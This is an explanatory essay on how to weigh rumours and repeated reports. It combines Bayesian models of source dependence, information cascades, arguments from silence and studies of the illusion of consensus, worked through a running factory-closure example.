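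Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, apply their model of uncertain reliability to this question. If a source is reliable with probability r, and an unreliable one says "yes" with probability a, they prove that two positive reports from one source support the claim more strongly than one each from two independent sources whenever

**(1 − a) × (1 − r) > 1/2**

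This requires a source that the listener doesn't much trust and that would seldom say "yes" by chance. In their example, r and a are both 0.2, and the claim starts at 50%. Two positive reports from one source raise it to 80%, compared with 77% for one report from each of two sources. An unreliable source would say "yes" twice only 4% of the time, so a source that does is probably reliable.

The factory figures don't meet this condition. They correspond to a 45% chance that a colleague is reliable and a 27% chance that an unreliable one reports the closure anyway. The product is about 0.40, so two independent colleagues are still better than one. But if the listener asked the same colleague twice and she said "yes" both times, the model would raise the probability of closure from 31% to 57%, nearly as much as a report from someone else would.

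This is hard to accept, because a colleague who made up a story on Monday will remember it on Tuesday. Claveau (2013) makes a similar objection about scientific instruments in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, that appeared to travel faster than light. Sceptical physicists suspected a fault in the equipment. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment would not have persuaded them, because the same fault would have produced the same result.

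Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer, whatever the truth. A second report from it then adds nothing, and two independent sources are always better than one. This assumption fits most rumours, since people rarely change a story at random. Bovens and Hartmann's version fits someone who answers carelessly and can't remember what she said. An interviewer who repeats a question a month later is trying to detect such a person.

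Claveau then considered sources that are only partly independent. A second neutrino experiment, ICARUS, had its own detector but used the same beam, so a fault in the beam could have caused errors in both. In Claveau's model of such cases, making sources more independent can weaken their joint support for a claim, but only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found a flaw in this result. Claveau's measure of degrees of independence sometimes produces negative probabilities. In one case, the chance that one source is reliable while the other is biased towards "no" is −0.32%. Landes proposes a simpler measure that mixes full dependence and full independence, with equal parts of each at the halfway point. With this measure, more independence always strengthens support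 in Claveau's model, but the exceptions in Bovens and Hartmann's model are unchanged.

In the factory example, the halfway point on Landes's scale gives a probability of 38%. Assuming an even chance that the second colleague only repeats the first gives the same result, because both calculations average the dependent and independent cases. Landes examined only two reports at a time and acknowledged that other measures might give different results.

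The thesis can also fail when one source reports different signs of the same thing. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give figures that could describe an informant at the factory. Suppose the factory is as likely to close as not, and there is a 75% chance that the informant is reliable. She could report two signs of closure, such as a cancelled insurance policy and a buyer for the machines. Each appears in 33% of factories that are closing and 1% of those that are not. The probability of closure rises to 79% when she reports the first sign, but falls to 67% when she also reports the second.

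This happens because both signs would appear together in only about 11% of closing factories, so an informant who reports both has been either lucky or biased. The chance that she would report signs of closure regardless of the truth starts at 8%, then rises to 39% after her first report and 67% after her second. If she had only repeated the first sign, the probability of closure would have stayed at 79%. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes and Destercke (2025) found in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* that the thesis can also fail for people who express their beliefs as ranges instead of exact probabilities.

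The rule of thumb still seems sound for rumours. The exceptions mostly involve sources that answer at random, sources that are unlikely to be reliable, or several reports from one person. None of them is a reason to prefer a colleague who heard the story in the canteen to one with separate information.

Two reports can also weaken each other because of their content. Rancourt (2016), in *The More Evidence Heuristic*, imagines a club whose members may never cross the Tropic of Capricorn. Shopping at a certain store is good evidence of membership, and so is drinking at a certain bar. But the store and the bar are on opposite sides of the tropic, so a man who goes to both cannot be a member.

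At the factory, one colleague may say it is closing because the firm has run out of money, and another that it is closing because the firm has bought a larger site. Either reason would support the rumour, but they are unlikely to both be true. A listener who only counts the people predicting a closure would miss this conflict.

Rancourt proves that two pieces of evidence which each support a claim also support it together under two conditions. The first is that, if the claim is true, they occur together at least as often as they would by chance. The second is that, if the claim is false, they occur together no more often than they would by chance. Conflicting reasons can fail the first condition, while copied rumours usually fail the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so partly copied reports may still support a rumour together.

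### When someone has already combined the reports

All these calculations assume that the listener hears each report directly, but often one person talks to several others and passes on only a conclusion. Pilditch and colleagues argue that in such cases Bayesian networks, the diagrams they use to calculate the effects of dependence, fail for reasons unrelated to loops or the size of the network.

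In their example, the two friends, Alex and Jessie, tell a third person, Danny, about the storm, and the listener hears only from Danny. It should still matter whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast. To include Danny in the network, the listener has to say how likely Danny is to predict a storm after each combination of reports. Pilditch and colleagues suppose he predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends do, 50% if they disagree and 30% if neither does. The network then gives a 57% chance of a storm whether or not the friends heard the same forecast.

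Pilditch and colleagues say this happens because they described Danny in the same way in both cases. But it also depends on the numbers they chose. Because 50% is halfway between 30% and 70%, how often the friends agree makes no difference. Suppose instead that Danny predicts a storm only when both friends do. His prediction then makes a storm 82% likely if the friends heard separate forecasts and 76% likely if they heard the same one, just as if the listener had spoken to the friends directly. A network can therefore account for dependence that Danny doesn't know about, if the listener knows how Danny combines what he hears.

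The more fundamental part of their argument still holds. The numbers for Danny describe what he does, and the network provides no way to calculate what he should do. A sensible Danny who knew that his friends had heard the same forecast would give their agreement less weight. To include this in the network, the listener would have to decide how much less, which is what the network was supposed to calculate. Calculating what an ideal Danny would say doesn't help much either, because the listener's report came from the real Danny, who may not reason that way.

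The listener could also discount the same dependence twice. Suppose the office manager has asked ten people about the closure, realised that eight of them were repeating the driver, and concluded that the closure is only fairly likely. A listener who hears about the ten conversations and discounts her conclusion for copying will set the probability too low. But if the manager didn't notice the copying, a listener who accepts her conclusion as it stands will be too confident.

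Most people in a wider network are like Danny, and the listener doesn't know most of them or who they have talked to. Pilditch and colleagues point out that computer models of social networks usually avoid this problem by having each simulated person treat all their contacts as independent. This false assumption can lead the simulated people to count the same evidence more than once and become too confident.

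They suggest some practical remedies instead, including a prediction market, in which people bet on whether something will happen. Someone with good evidence that the current price is wrong can profit by betting heavily against it, which may partly correct for copied opinions.

A simpler remedy is to pass on details. If three people say that someone saw a bear, the listener can't tell how many sightings there were. If all three say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at ten in the evening, the listener can tell there was only one.

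## Reading how widely a rumour has spread, and who is silent

When a rumour has spread through a whole workforce, a listener can't question everyone who has passed it on. But they may know roughly how many people are repeating it, and may notice that some people who ought to know have said nothing. Both facts can be evidence, though it is easy to give too much weight to the number of people repeating it.

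### The argument from survival

In "Rumour Has It" (2006), David Coady calls rumours an "important and irreplaceable" source of knowledge. In passages that Dentith quotes, Coady says that a claim becomes a rumour only after passing through quite a large number of people and that, other things being equal, it is more likely to survive if those people are reliable. So anyone who hears a rumour has some evidence that many people found it plausible, and that many of them were reliable. This is some evidence that the rumour is true.

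Dentith also describes what happens each time a rumour is passed on. Ewan, who passed on the story about his boss Cindy and her former employee Alice, later remembers seeing them together at an office party. He assumes it was the same party and starts saying that they were already a couple. If Amanda knows that Alice began dating someone else that night, his new version should not spread further. If she remembers the two sharing a taxi home, it probably will. Another of Dentith's examples is the accurate rumour of Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, which appeared on Twitter almost an hour before the White House press conference.

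A rumour's survival as it passes from person to person could be evidence that it is true. Suppose that one employee in five can check a rumour that their firm will close, and that these checkers stop half of the false rumours they hear and none of the true ones. Everyone else passes on whatever they hear. A false rumour then gets past each person 90% of the time, and past ten people in a row about 35% of the time, while a true one always gets through. A rumour that has passed through ten people therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 in its favour, which raises the probability of closure from 10% to 24%. Passing through twenty raises it to 48%, although most of the twenty know nothing about the firm's plans.

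### Where the argument fails

If nobody can check the rumour, the ratio is 1 however far the rumour spreads. Dentith mentions leaflets that circulated in North Maluku, Indonesia, in 1999 and 2000, repeating hearsay about Christian or Muslim "enemies". The hearsay gained authority from being in print and helped set off communal violence. Few readers can have had any way to find out what the other side was planning.

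The checkers must also work separately. If each assumes that someone else has already checked the story, only the first check happens, and the ratio stays at 1.1. If they all call the same supervisor, they have in effect made one check, and if the supervisor is mistaken, none of them will find out that the rumour is false.

Another difficulty is that Dentith's hearers test a rumour only for plausibility. In a frightened workforce, a false rumour of closure would pass this test easily, while a true rumour of expansion might die out. Dentith accepts that plausibility can mislead, and suggests that conspiracy theories spread fast in some communities because they fit what people there already think. A rumour's survival is then evidence of what the community believes, and it supports the rumour itself only if those beliefs are well informed. This fits the measured accuracy of rumours, which is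 high in workplaces and low after disasters.

Dentith treats rumour-mongering as the exception, but leaves it to social scientists to establish how common it is. A rumour-monger can pass for someone who is sincerely asking about a rumour, and may tailor the story to suit the hearer. Even if rumour-mongering is rare, it can do damage, because one person with a large audience can account for most of a rumour's circulation.

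### Information cascades

In an *information cascade*, people adopt a belief because earlier people did, setting aside what they know themselves. This can happen even when everyone reasons carefully.

Suppose employees decide one after another whether to look for another job. Each can see what the earlier ones decided, but not why. Each also knows whether she has noticed a sign of closure in her own department. The chance that she has is 0.6 if the factory is closing and 0.15 if it is not. She starts looking if she thinks closure is at least 30% likely.

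1. The first employee notices a sign. Her probability rises from 10% to 31%, so she starts looking.
2. The second also notices a sign. She can tell from the first one's decision that she must have noticed one too, so she puts the probability at 64% and starts looking. Without a sign of her own, she would have put it at 17% and stayed.
3. The third notices nothing, which is evidence against closure. But because two colleagues are looking, she still puts the probability at 46%, and she starts looking as well.
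4. The fourth realises that the third would have done this with or without a sign, so she learns nothing from the third one's decision. She is in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after her.

Eventually a hundred people are looking for work because of what two of them saw, and the probability that the factory is closing is still only 64%. If it is not closing, all hundred have made the same mistake, even though about 83 of the 98 who followed the first two have seen no sign of closure themselves.

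If the employees had told one another what they had seen as well as what they had decided, the later ones would have added their own evidence and they would soon have found the mistake. A cascade can also end suddenly. An employee who had seen a new ten-year lease would not join in, and her refusal would suggest to others that she knew something. The listener should pay more attention to her than to the fortieth person to join in.

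Dentith describes a related account by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which pressure to conform is part of the reason people ignore evidence against a rumour that most of their peers find plausible. Such people may say one thing around their peers and another in private, so it is worth asking them alone.

### Why interesting rumours spread anyway

Cuonzo discusses a mathematical model by Nekovee and colleagues that treats a rumour like an infection. When someone who is spreading the rumour meets someone who hasn't heard it, the second person starts spreading it at a rate λ. When a spreader meets someone who already knows it, the spreader loses interest and stops at a rate α. In the simplest case, where people meet at random and stop for no other reason, the share of people who eventually hear the rumour, R, satisfies

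**R = 1 − e^(−(1 + λ/α)R)**

If λ and α are equal, about 80% of people hear the rumour. If λ is twice α, 94% do, and if it is half α, 58% do. Whether the rumour is true affects how far it spreads only if it changes one of these rates. An exciting false rumour could therefore reach many more people than a dull true one.

Nekovee and colleagues take λ to reflect how urgent or credible the rumour is. Cuonzo objects that people's willingness to spread a rumour often depends on what they already believed and has little to do with its credibility. In 1948 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that rumours spread most when the subject is important and the evidence ambiguous. Cuonzo would replace "important" with "interesting", since rumours about celebrities travel fast without affecting anyone's life. If Allport and Postman were right about ambiguity, rumours spread best where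 hearers are least able to check them, which is a problem for Coady. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, fear and outrage also make people more likely to believe and share a rumour.

People may also spread a rumour they doubt to warn others. Cuonzo's example is Pat, a teacher, who hears from a stranger that there may be a gunman in the building and sees a colleague about to go in. If everyone in Pat's position gives a warning because ignoring a true one would be so dangerous, the rumour will soon be all over the campus, whether or not there is a gunman.

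### Which reports would have arrived anyway?

Before counting the people who report a closure, the listener should ask how many would report it if the rumour were false, and why these reports arrived and not others. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a biased coin to show how much this matters. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

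If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Yudkowsky argues that the listener must consider the rule the speaker followed as well as what the speaker said.

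The same three reports of a closure can likewise mean very different things. Suppose the factory has 300 employees whose reports are conditionally independent. Each, like the tight-lipped colleague described earlier, would pass on the rumour with probability 0.04 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false.

| How the listener got three reports | Likelihood ratio | Probability of closure |
|---|---|---|
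| The listener picked three people, and all three reported it | 64 | 88% |
| A friend went round all 300 looking for three people who would report it, and found them | 1.7 | 16% |
| The listener asked all 300, and only three reported it | about 1/146 | below 0.1% |

In the second row, the friend would find three such people in nearly every closing factory, but also in 58% of factories that stay open, since about three employees in 300 would report a false rumour. In the third row, a real closure would have produced about twelve reports, so three are too few.

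Rumours on social media usually resemble the second row. Among millions of users, a few will post almost any claim. Readers see those posts, but not how many people knew of nothing to report.

Yudkowsky also considers a salesman who must tell the truth but may leave out whatever he likes. One remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite motive, as courts do. At the factory, the listener could ask a manager who wants staff to stay for evidence against a closure. Yudkowsky warns against using selective evidence as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. If the listener already knows the case for the factory staying open, a colleague who presents only the case for closure may still have found relevant evidence.

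### If it were true, would the listener have heard?

In the last row of the table, the 297 people with nothing to report outweighed the three who reported a closure. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this kind of reasoning, which takes the form "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". It depends on what Goldberg calls *coverage*, meaning how reliably a person's sources find out about a subject and report it. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, sets out five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for a true belief of this kind to count as knowledge. For someone who relies on a local newspaper's silence about the factory, they would be:

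- The newspaper is in the habit of reporting on local employers.
- It reliably discovers planned closures and publishes what it discovers.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The listener has seen no such report.
- The listener would have seen one if the paper had printed it.

The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the chance that the listener would have seen a report by now if the closure were real. Suppose two independent colleagues have brought the listener to 64%, and there is a 2% chance that the paper would by now have wrongly reported a closure that isn't coming. If the paper works independently of the colleagues, its silence has these effects:

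| Chance that the listener would have seen a report of a real closure | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of closure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 59% |

A newspaper's silence can thus outweigh the word of two sincere colleagues, but only if its coverage is very good. If the paper has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps (looking into the factory, finding out, publishing in time and reaching the listener), the listener has only a 66% chance of hearing the news from it.

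In *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Bayruns García describes two people who reject a story because they haven't seen it in the news. This reasoning works in the first case and fails in the second. Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the story because the major newspapers would have reported it. Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects this because he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example, the story is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. Bayruns García argues that prejudice makes news organisations less likely to uncover such treatment, and that the structure of an unjust society makes the reports they publish less likely to reach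 people like Jim.

Goldberg gives other examples in the Illinois Times. Anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume that it is standing. The same reasoning would be risky about conditions in the local prison, which a reader's favourite outlets may never cover. Goldberg adds that many people still expect as much local news as they used to get, although there are now far fewer local outlets. A factory closure in a small town that a paper would once have found could easily go unreported now because nobody is looking for such stories.

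### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The former American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used this slogan to answer critics of the Iraq war, who pointed to the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) say they think he was wrong to use it there. They argue that if someone's sources would provide good evidence for a claim whenever it was true, and good evidence against it whenever it was false, then having no good evidence for the claim is good evidence against it.

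The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule, because the absence of a report that would have supported a claim always counts at least slightly against it. But the effect can be so small that the slogan is good practical advice. For example, silence means little on the first evening of a rumour, because nobody has had time to find out whether it is true.

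Silence means little if the people who know would keep quiet whether or not the rumour is true. If an accountant never discusses the firm's plans, the fact that he hasn't mentioned a closure is not evidence against one. But if the firm would have to consult a shop steward about a closure, and she would tell her members at once, the rumour is much less likely to be true if she has heard nothing. Refusing to answer is also different from silence. If a manager who normally laughs off rumours suddenly won't discuss this one, the change may be evidence that it is true.

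A source may also be silent because the news never reached it. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that the philosopher Axel Gelfert makes "epistemic penetration" a condition for relying on silence, meaning that the evidence must spread beyond whoever first discovers it. A national paper may depend on a news agency, which depends on a reporter in the town. If the agency has no reporter there, several national papers will be silent for the same reason, so their silences are not independent.

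Gelfert also considers places where reliable news is scarce. There, official silence is weak evidence against a rumour, and the rumour may carry information people could not get otherwise. Gelfert therefore sees a trade-off between trusting official sources to cover what matters and trusting rumours. Coady similarly allows that in some societies rumours may be more reliable than official information.

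This is a good reason to listen to rumours under a censor or a secretive employer, but poor coverage only removes one reason for rejecting them and does not in itself make them more accurate. It may also leave people with nothing to check a rumour against, and then the rumour's survival is weaker evidence that it is true. People who distrust the press are in a similar position, since they won't take its silence as evidence against a story. This may partly explain the link that Ryan, in *Epistemic Coverage and Fake News*, sees between low trust in mainstream media and belief in fake news.

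A rumour gains support when it survives many informed hearers, but it can lose support if official sources stay silent for too long. Coady points out that a rumour stops being one once an appropriate official source confirms it, so most true rumours are no longer rumours after many months. Suppose the firm would announce a real closure within six months 80% of the time, and a false rumour would still be circulating after six months 70% of the time. A rumour that is still unconfirmed at six months then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. This brings a listener who had reached 31% after one colleague's report back down to 11%.

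### Copies made by machines

Automated accounts (bots) can repost a claim thousands of times. A bot that reposts everything from a particular account is a non-discriminating reflector, so the listener should count the original post once and ignore the copies. People can produce copies too, as when thousands of voters sign the same form letter to a politician. The number of letters may indicate how many people care about the issue, but it is not evidence for the letter's factual claims.

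A repost can add a little evidence if the person sharing it is selective about whom she trusts, like the colleague who repeated stories only from reliable people. But many people share posts on impulse, and the share button makes it easy to do so without thinking. Unless the listener knows something about how the person chooses what to share, it is safer to treat her repost as a copy.

Removing the bots from the count does not undo all their effects, because real people may have believed the rumour after seeing how popular it looked. Suppose the first two job-seekers in the cascade had been fake accounts on a staff message board, which someone would have set up whether or not the factory was closing. If the third employee took them for colleagues, she would have started looking for work without any sign of closure of her own, and so would the 97 after her. All 98 would be real people making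 sincere decisions, but the probability that the factory was closing would still be 10%.

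## How people misjudge repeated reports, and what corrects them

Few people work out likelihood ratios when they hear a rumour. To learn how people judge rumours instead, psychologists have shown them several reports that agree and varied whether those reports share a source.

### Four articles, one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked 240 American adults to read invented news articles about Japan's economy. A third read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The rest read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. For half of this second group, each optimistic article cited a different expert, and for the other half, all four cited the same expert. The articles contained the same information in slightly different words. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

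Four articles citing four different experts produced an average rating 15 points higher than a single optimistic article did, and four articles citing the same expert produced a rating 13 points higher. The two-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants had not simply overlooked the repeated name, since they later picked the experts they had read about from a list of ten with better than chance accuracy. When the researchers excluded participants who did badly at this, the effect of repeating one expert grew from 13 points to 16.

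Yousif and colleagues ran four more experiments of the same size with some changes:

| What participants read or did | Extra points when four reports cited different sources | Extra points when four reports cited one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
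| News articles, counting only people who had just said that different sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

The experiment with student essays tested whether participants were trusting journalists to have checked their expert. Students writing about tax policy were very unlikely to have checked theirs, but the result was the same. Each essay in favour of the tax also gave the same six facts, so reading four of them provided no more information than reading one.

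When people rate four articles that share one source the same as four articles with different sources, they may be giving too much weight to the first set, too little to the second, or both.

In the bear experiment, by contrast, four articles quoting one student who had seen a bear were barely more convincing than one article, while four articles quoting four students were much more convincing. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when the truth is hard to observe directly. Anyone can see a bear, but an economic forecast depends on interpretation. A factory rumour could be of either kind, since one colleague may have seen the landlord's letter while another is drawing conclusions from the lack of overtime.

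### When a shared source does make a difference

Another explanation is that participants did not think the four economists were independent. Alister, Perfors and Ransom (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, point out that several economists could easily be relying on the same data. They describe a study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes that used election polls, where it is easier to see what independence means. Americans read four posts predicting that a candidate would win an invented election and one predicting the opposite. They found the four posts more convincing when those posts cited four polling companies rather than one.

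UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that this happened when participants understood that the pollsters had gathered their evidence independently. The researchers repeated the study with 365 more people, and the result was the same whether the posts came from news outlets or from individuals who endorsed the polls with emojis.

Alister and colleagues tested a wider range of claims, such as the claim that narcissists are more politically engaged. In their first experiment, 111 people rated twelve claims before and after reading four posts about each. Every poster gave an opinion and shared a news story about a university study or an expert's view. Four people sharing four different stories changed participants' minds no more than four people sharing the same one. The researchers wondered whether having four posters had distracted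 participants from the number of stories, so they repeated the experiment with 109 people and had one person write all four posts, but the number of stories still made no difference.

In a third experiment, with 105 people, the posters made it clear that reading the study had led them to their opinion. This time the number of studies seemed to matter, but four studies were more persuasive than one only when they supported a claim, and were less persuasive than one when they opposed it. A statistical model that accounted for independence predicted the ratings only marginally better than one that ignored it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' explanation that people consider a source's independence only when they can see that the speaker relied on it. But the explanation does fit the findings about the bear and the polls. A journalist who reports a bear sighting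 is obviously relying on the witness, whereas someone who shares an article about narcissists may have formed the opinion years earlier.

Most of these experiments stopped at four reports in agreement, but Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) went up to ten in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*. They showed 132 people posts about genetically modified crops, beginning with one expert in favour and one against. Three sets of three posts followed, all in favour. Some participants saw a new expert in every post, and others saw the same expert each time, quoted by a different news outlet.

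Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups over the first three extra posts. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment with 146 people found the same pattern when the posts opposed the crops. So people eventually stop gaining confidence from repetition, but only after the first few repeats have raised it. The researchers excluded anyone whose memory of the experts' names was badly wrong, so the results describe people who had some idea of how many experts there were.

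Repetition can also increase belief regardless of the sources, because a familiar statement is easier to process and people tend to mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a study in which people saw trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks. The statements came to seem truer, whether they were true or false, but most of the increase came from the first five to ten exposures.

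People can also respond to a shared background. In the experiments by Madsen and colleagues in which trust in a source fell and then recovered, participants read matching predictions from three experts. In one scenario, economists predicted a stock market crash, and in the other, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow. In the first experiment, the 100 participants then learned that all three experts had studied at the same school. If the school had a bad reputation, participants became less confident in either prediction. If it had a good reputation, they became somewhat less confident about the crash but not about the salmon.

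In the second experiment, also with 100 people, participants did not know whether the school was good or bad. The 51 who learned that the experts had attended the same school lowered their estimates, while the 49 who learned that the experts had attended different schools did not. This is a sensible response to a fairly subtle kind of dependence, but the researchers had made the link hard to miss by announcing it after the predictions and again in the question asking for a new estimate.

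### Correlation neglect when accuracy pays

Participants in these studies lost nothing by answering carelessly. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, however, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) paid people according to how accurately they estimated an unknown number. Some participants saw several independent estimates of it. Others saw one of these estimates directly, but each of the rest had been averaged with that first estimate by an intermediary. They knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could tell that the first estimate was part of every figure they saw.

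Suppose four colleagues separately estimate that the factory has 30, 18, 20 and 12 weeks left, an average of 20. Before speaking to the listener, the last three each hear the first colleague's figure and average it with their own. The listener then hears 30, 24, 25 and 21, an average of 25, because the first colleague's estimate now also makes up half the weight of each of the other three. A listener who knows this happened can recover the original estimates. For example, doubling the second figure and subtracting the first gives 48 − 30 = 18, the second colleague's own estimate.

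Many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants treated the averaged figures as if they were separate evidence, which economists call *correlation neglect*. As a result, their estimates moved too far towards the number that all the reports shared. Other participants corrected for this, and most had the arithmetic skills to do so. The main difficulty seems to have been recognising what kind of problem it was.

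### Noticing dependence without using it

People may know that repeated reports are worth less and still not apply that knowledge. Before participants in one experiment read the articles about Japan, Yousif and colleagues asked them to imagine reading several articles that agreed. Half said the articles would be more believable if each cited its own source, a third said it would make no difference, and 16% preferred a single source.

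The fourth row of the table covers the half of participants who had just said that different sources are more believable. Four articles citing one expert still raised their confidence by 14 points, six points less than four experts did. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 79 people, too few to rule out that they gave somewhat less weight to articles repeating one expert.

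Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, asked 80 participants to judge both a medical case and a criminal one. Each case began with a 10% chance that the patient had a tumour or that the suspect was guilty. Two investigators, a novice who was right 80% of the time and a senior who was right 95% of the time, then reported that this was true. In one of the two cases, the second investigator had read the first one's report before starting work.

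On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 if the second investigator had read the first report and 11 if not. They also saw more dependence when a novice had read a senior's report than when a senior had read a novice's, which makes sense because a novice has more reason to defer. Yet their final estimates hardly differed, averaging 84% for dependent reports and 87% for independent ones.

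The novice's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, like a colleague's in the factory, and the senior's has a ratio of 19, so independent reports from both should bring the probability to 89%, close to what participants said. If the second investigator had only copied the first, the probability should have stayed at 31% after a novice's report or 68% after a senior's. The investigators in the study also examined the case themselves, so the right answer for dependent reports is between these figures and 89%. A senior who reads a novice's report might well ignore it, and a discount of three points could then be about right. But participants gave no larger discount when the novice had read the senior's report.

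Participants who saw more dependence raised their estimates less after the second report, but the link was weak, explaining only about 4% of the variation between responses. Strittmatter and colleagues suspect that the difference in reliability distracted people. They describe an earlier study, also involving Pilditch, about two investigators of a plane crash. Participants in that study gave more weight to independent reports when the investigators were equally reliable, but took much less account of dependence when one investigator was more reliable than the other.

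*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) compared which source people choose with how much they then believe it. The analysis covered 465 people who imagined investigating a warehouse fire for an insurance company. An expert, Eric, reported arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not, or say that the two would be equally useful.

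Most participants preferred Jimmy, especially when all three experts worked for the same company and looked at the same evidence. When Robert and Jimmy came from other companies and examined different evidence, more participants thought their reports would be equally valuable. This is reasonable, because Robert would then add new evidence even though he had read Eric's report. But when both men agreed with Eric, participants were no more confident after Jimmy's report than after Robert's.

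The researchers warn that their design may explain this. Every participant read Robert's report first, then had to imagine not having seen it while judging Jimmy's, and people find it hard to set aside something they have just read. The sample text printed in the paper also describes Jimmy at this point as having seen Eric's report. If this is what participants read, and not just an error in the paper, they had little reason to treat the two men differently. The researchers add that people might do better with a more familiar situation than a warehouse fire, such as workplace gossip.

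### Undervaluing witnesses who really are independent

People also make the opposite mistake. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) asked 60 Americans to imagine managing a business where petty cash had gone missing. Theft and an innocent error were equally likely. One employee would report a real theft 95% of the time, while four others would do so only 15% of the time. Each of the five had a 10% chance of reporting a theft that had not happened, and the manager took their statements separately.

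Alan seldom speaks up, like the tight-lipped colleague at the factory, but his report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should somewhat raise our estimate of the probability of theft.

| Who reports a theft | Participants' median estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 58.5% | 60% |
| Brad and David | 60% | 69% |
| Alan, Brad, David and Edward | 65.5% | 84% |
| Chris | 90% | 90% |
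| Chris and Alan | 86.5% | 93% |
| Chris, Alan and Edward | 89% | 96% |

Participants judged single witnesses well but gave too little weight to agreement between witnesses. Adding a report from Alan, the weaker witness, to Chris's even lowered the median estimate. Only 18 of the 60 participants raised their estimates both when Alan backed up Chris and when Edward backed up the two of them.

Some people may have been averaging the witnesses instead of combining them. Averaging doesn't explain everything, because estimates rose as more of the weaker witnesses agreed, though not by enough. People may also have taken the 15% figure to mean that a witness was nearly always wrong, when it meant that the witness nearly always kept quiet.

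If people undervalue independent reports and overvalue repeated ones, they will find the two similarly convincing. In the factory example, three independent reports should raise the listener's probability to 88%, while three repetitions of one colleague's story should leave it at 31%. A listener who said 60% in both cases would be making both errors.

### Is it always a mistake?

Several writers who choose the same source may be vouching for it. Lackey argues similarly that a person who checks a source before relying on it adds support. Yousif, Aboody and Keil observe in *Any consensus will do* (2018) that if twenty news outlets repeat a story from one source, a reader may fairly assume that each did something to verify it. Writers may also name a single source simply to give honest credit to whoever said something first. Connor Desai and colleagues report that participants who saw one expert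 cited repeatedly often explained that they took this as a sign that the expert was especially credible.

How much confidence this could justify depends on how the writers choose whom to quote. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert who supports it has an even chance of being reliable. A reliable expert is always right, and an unreliable one is right half the time. The expert's support then raises the claim's probability to 75%. If four writers would have quoted this expert regardless of reliability, their articles leave the probability at 75%, whereas support from four independent experts would raise it to about 99%.

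Now suppose that each writer separately looks into the expert's record, and is twice as likely to quote a reliable expert as an unreliable one. If four writers choose the same expert, the odds that the expert is reliable rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The expert is then 94% likely to be reliable, and the claim is 97% likely to be true. If the four writers each quote a different expert, the claim is 99.8% likely to be true. A reader who believed writers chose their sources this carefully would be right to find the two sets of articles almost equally convincing.

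Most participants probably did not have this in mind. The student essays had the same effect as the news articles, even though students are poor judges of economic institutions. In another experiment, half of the participants said that a shared source was less believable, but they were still swayed by it. Yousif and colleagues concede, however, that even students might have acted as a filter by picking the source they found most persuasive.

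Writers can also choose a source because it supports what they already believe. Yousif and colleagues mention a study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80% of which relied on one self-proclaimed expert on polar bears who had done no relevant research. The bloggers' agreement on this person reflects their shared views and is little evidence that the claims were sound. Writers may also find an expert through one another's articles, in which case only the first writer chose the expert independently.

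Alister and colleagues defend the participants on different grounds. If people share an article because it supports what they already think, the article did not produce their opinion. Four people who share one article may then each have a separate reason for their view, while a group that shares four articles may have no good reasons. Counting the articles would be a mistake either way, so it can be sensible to ignore them until it is clear that someone relied on them.

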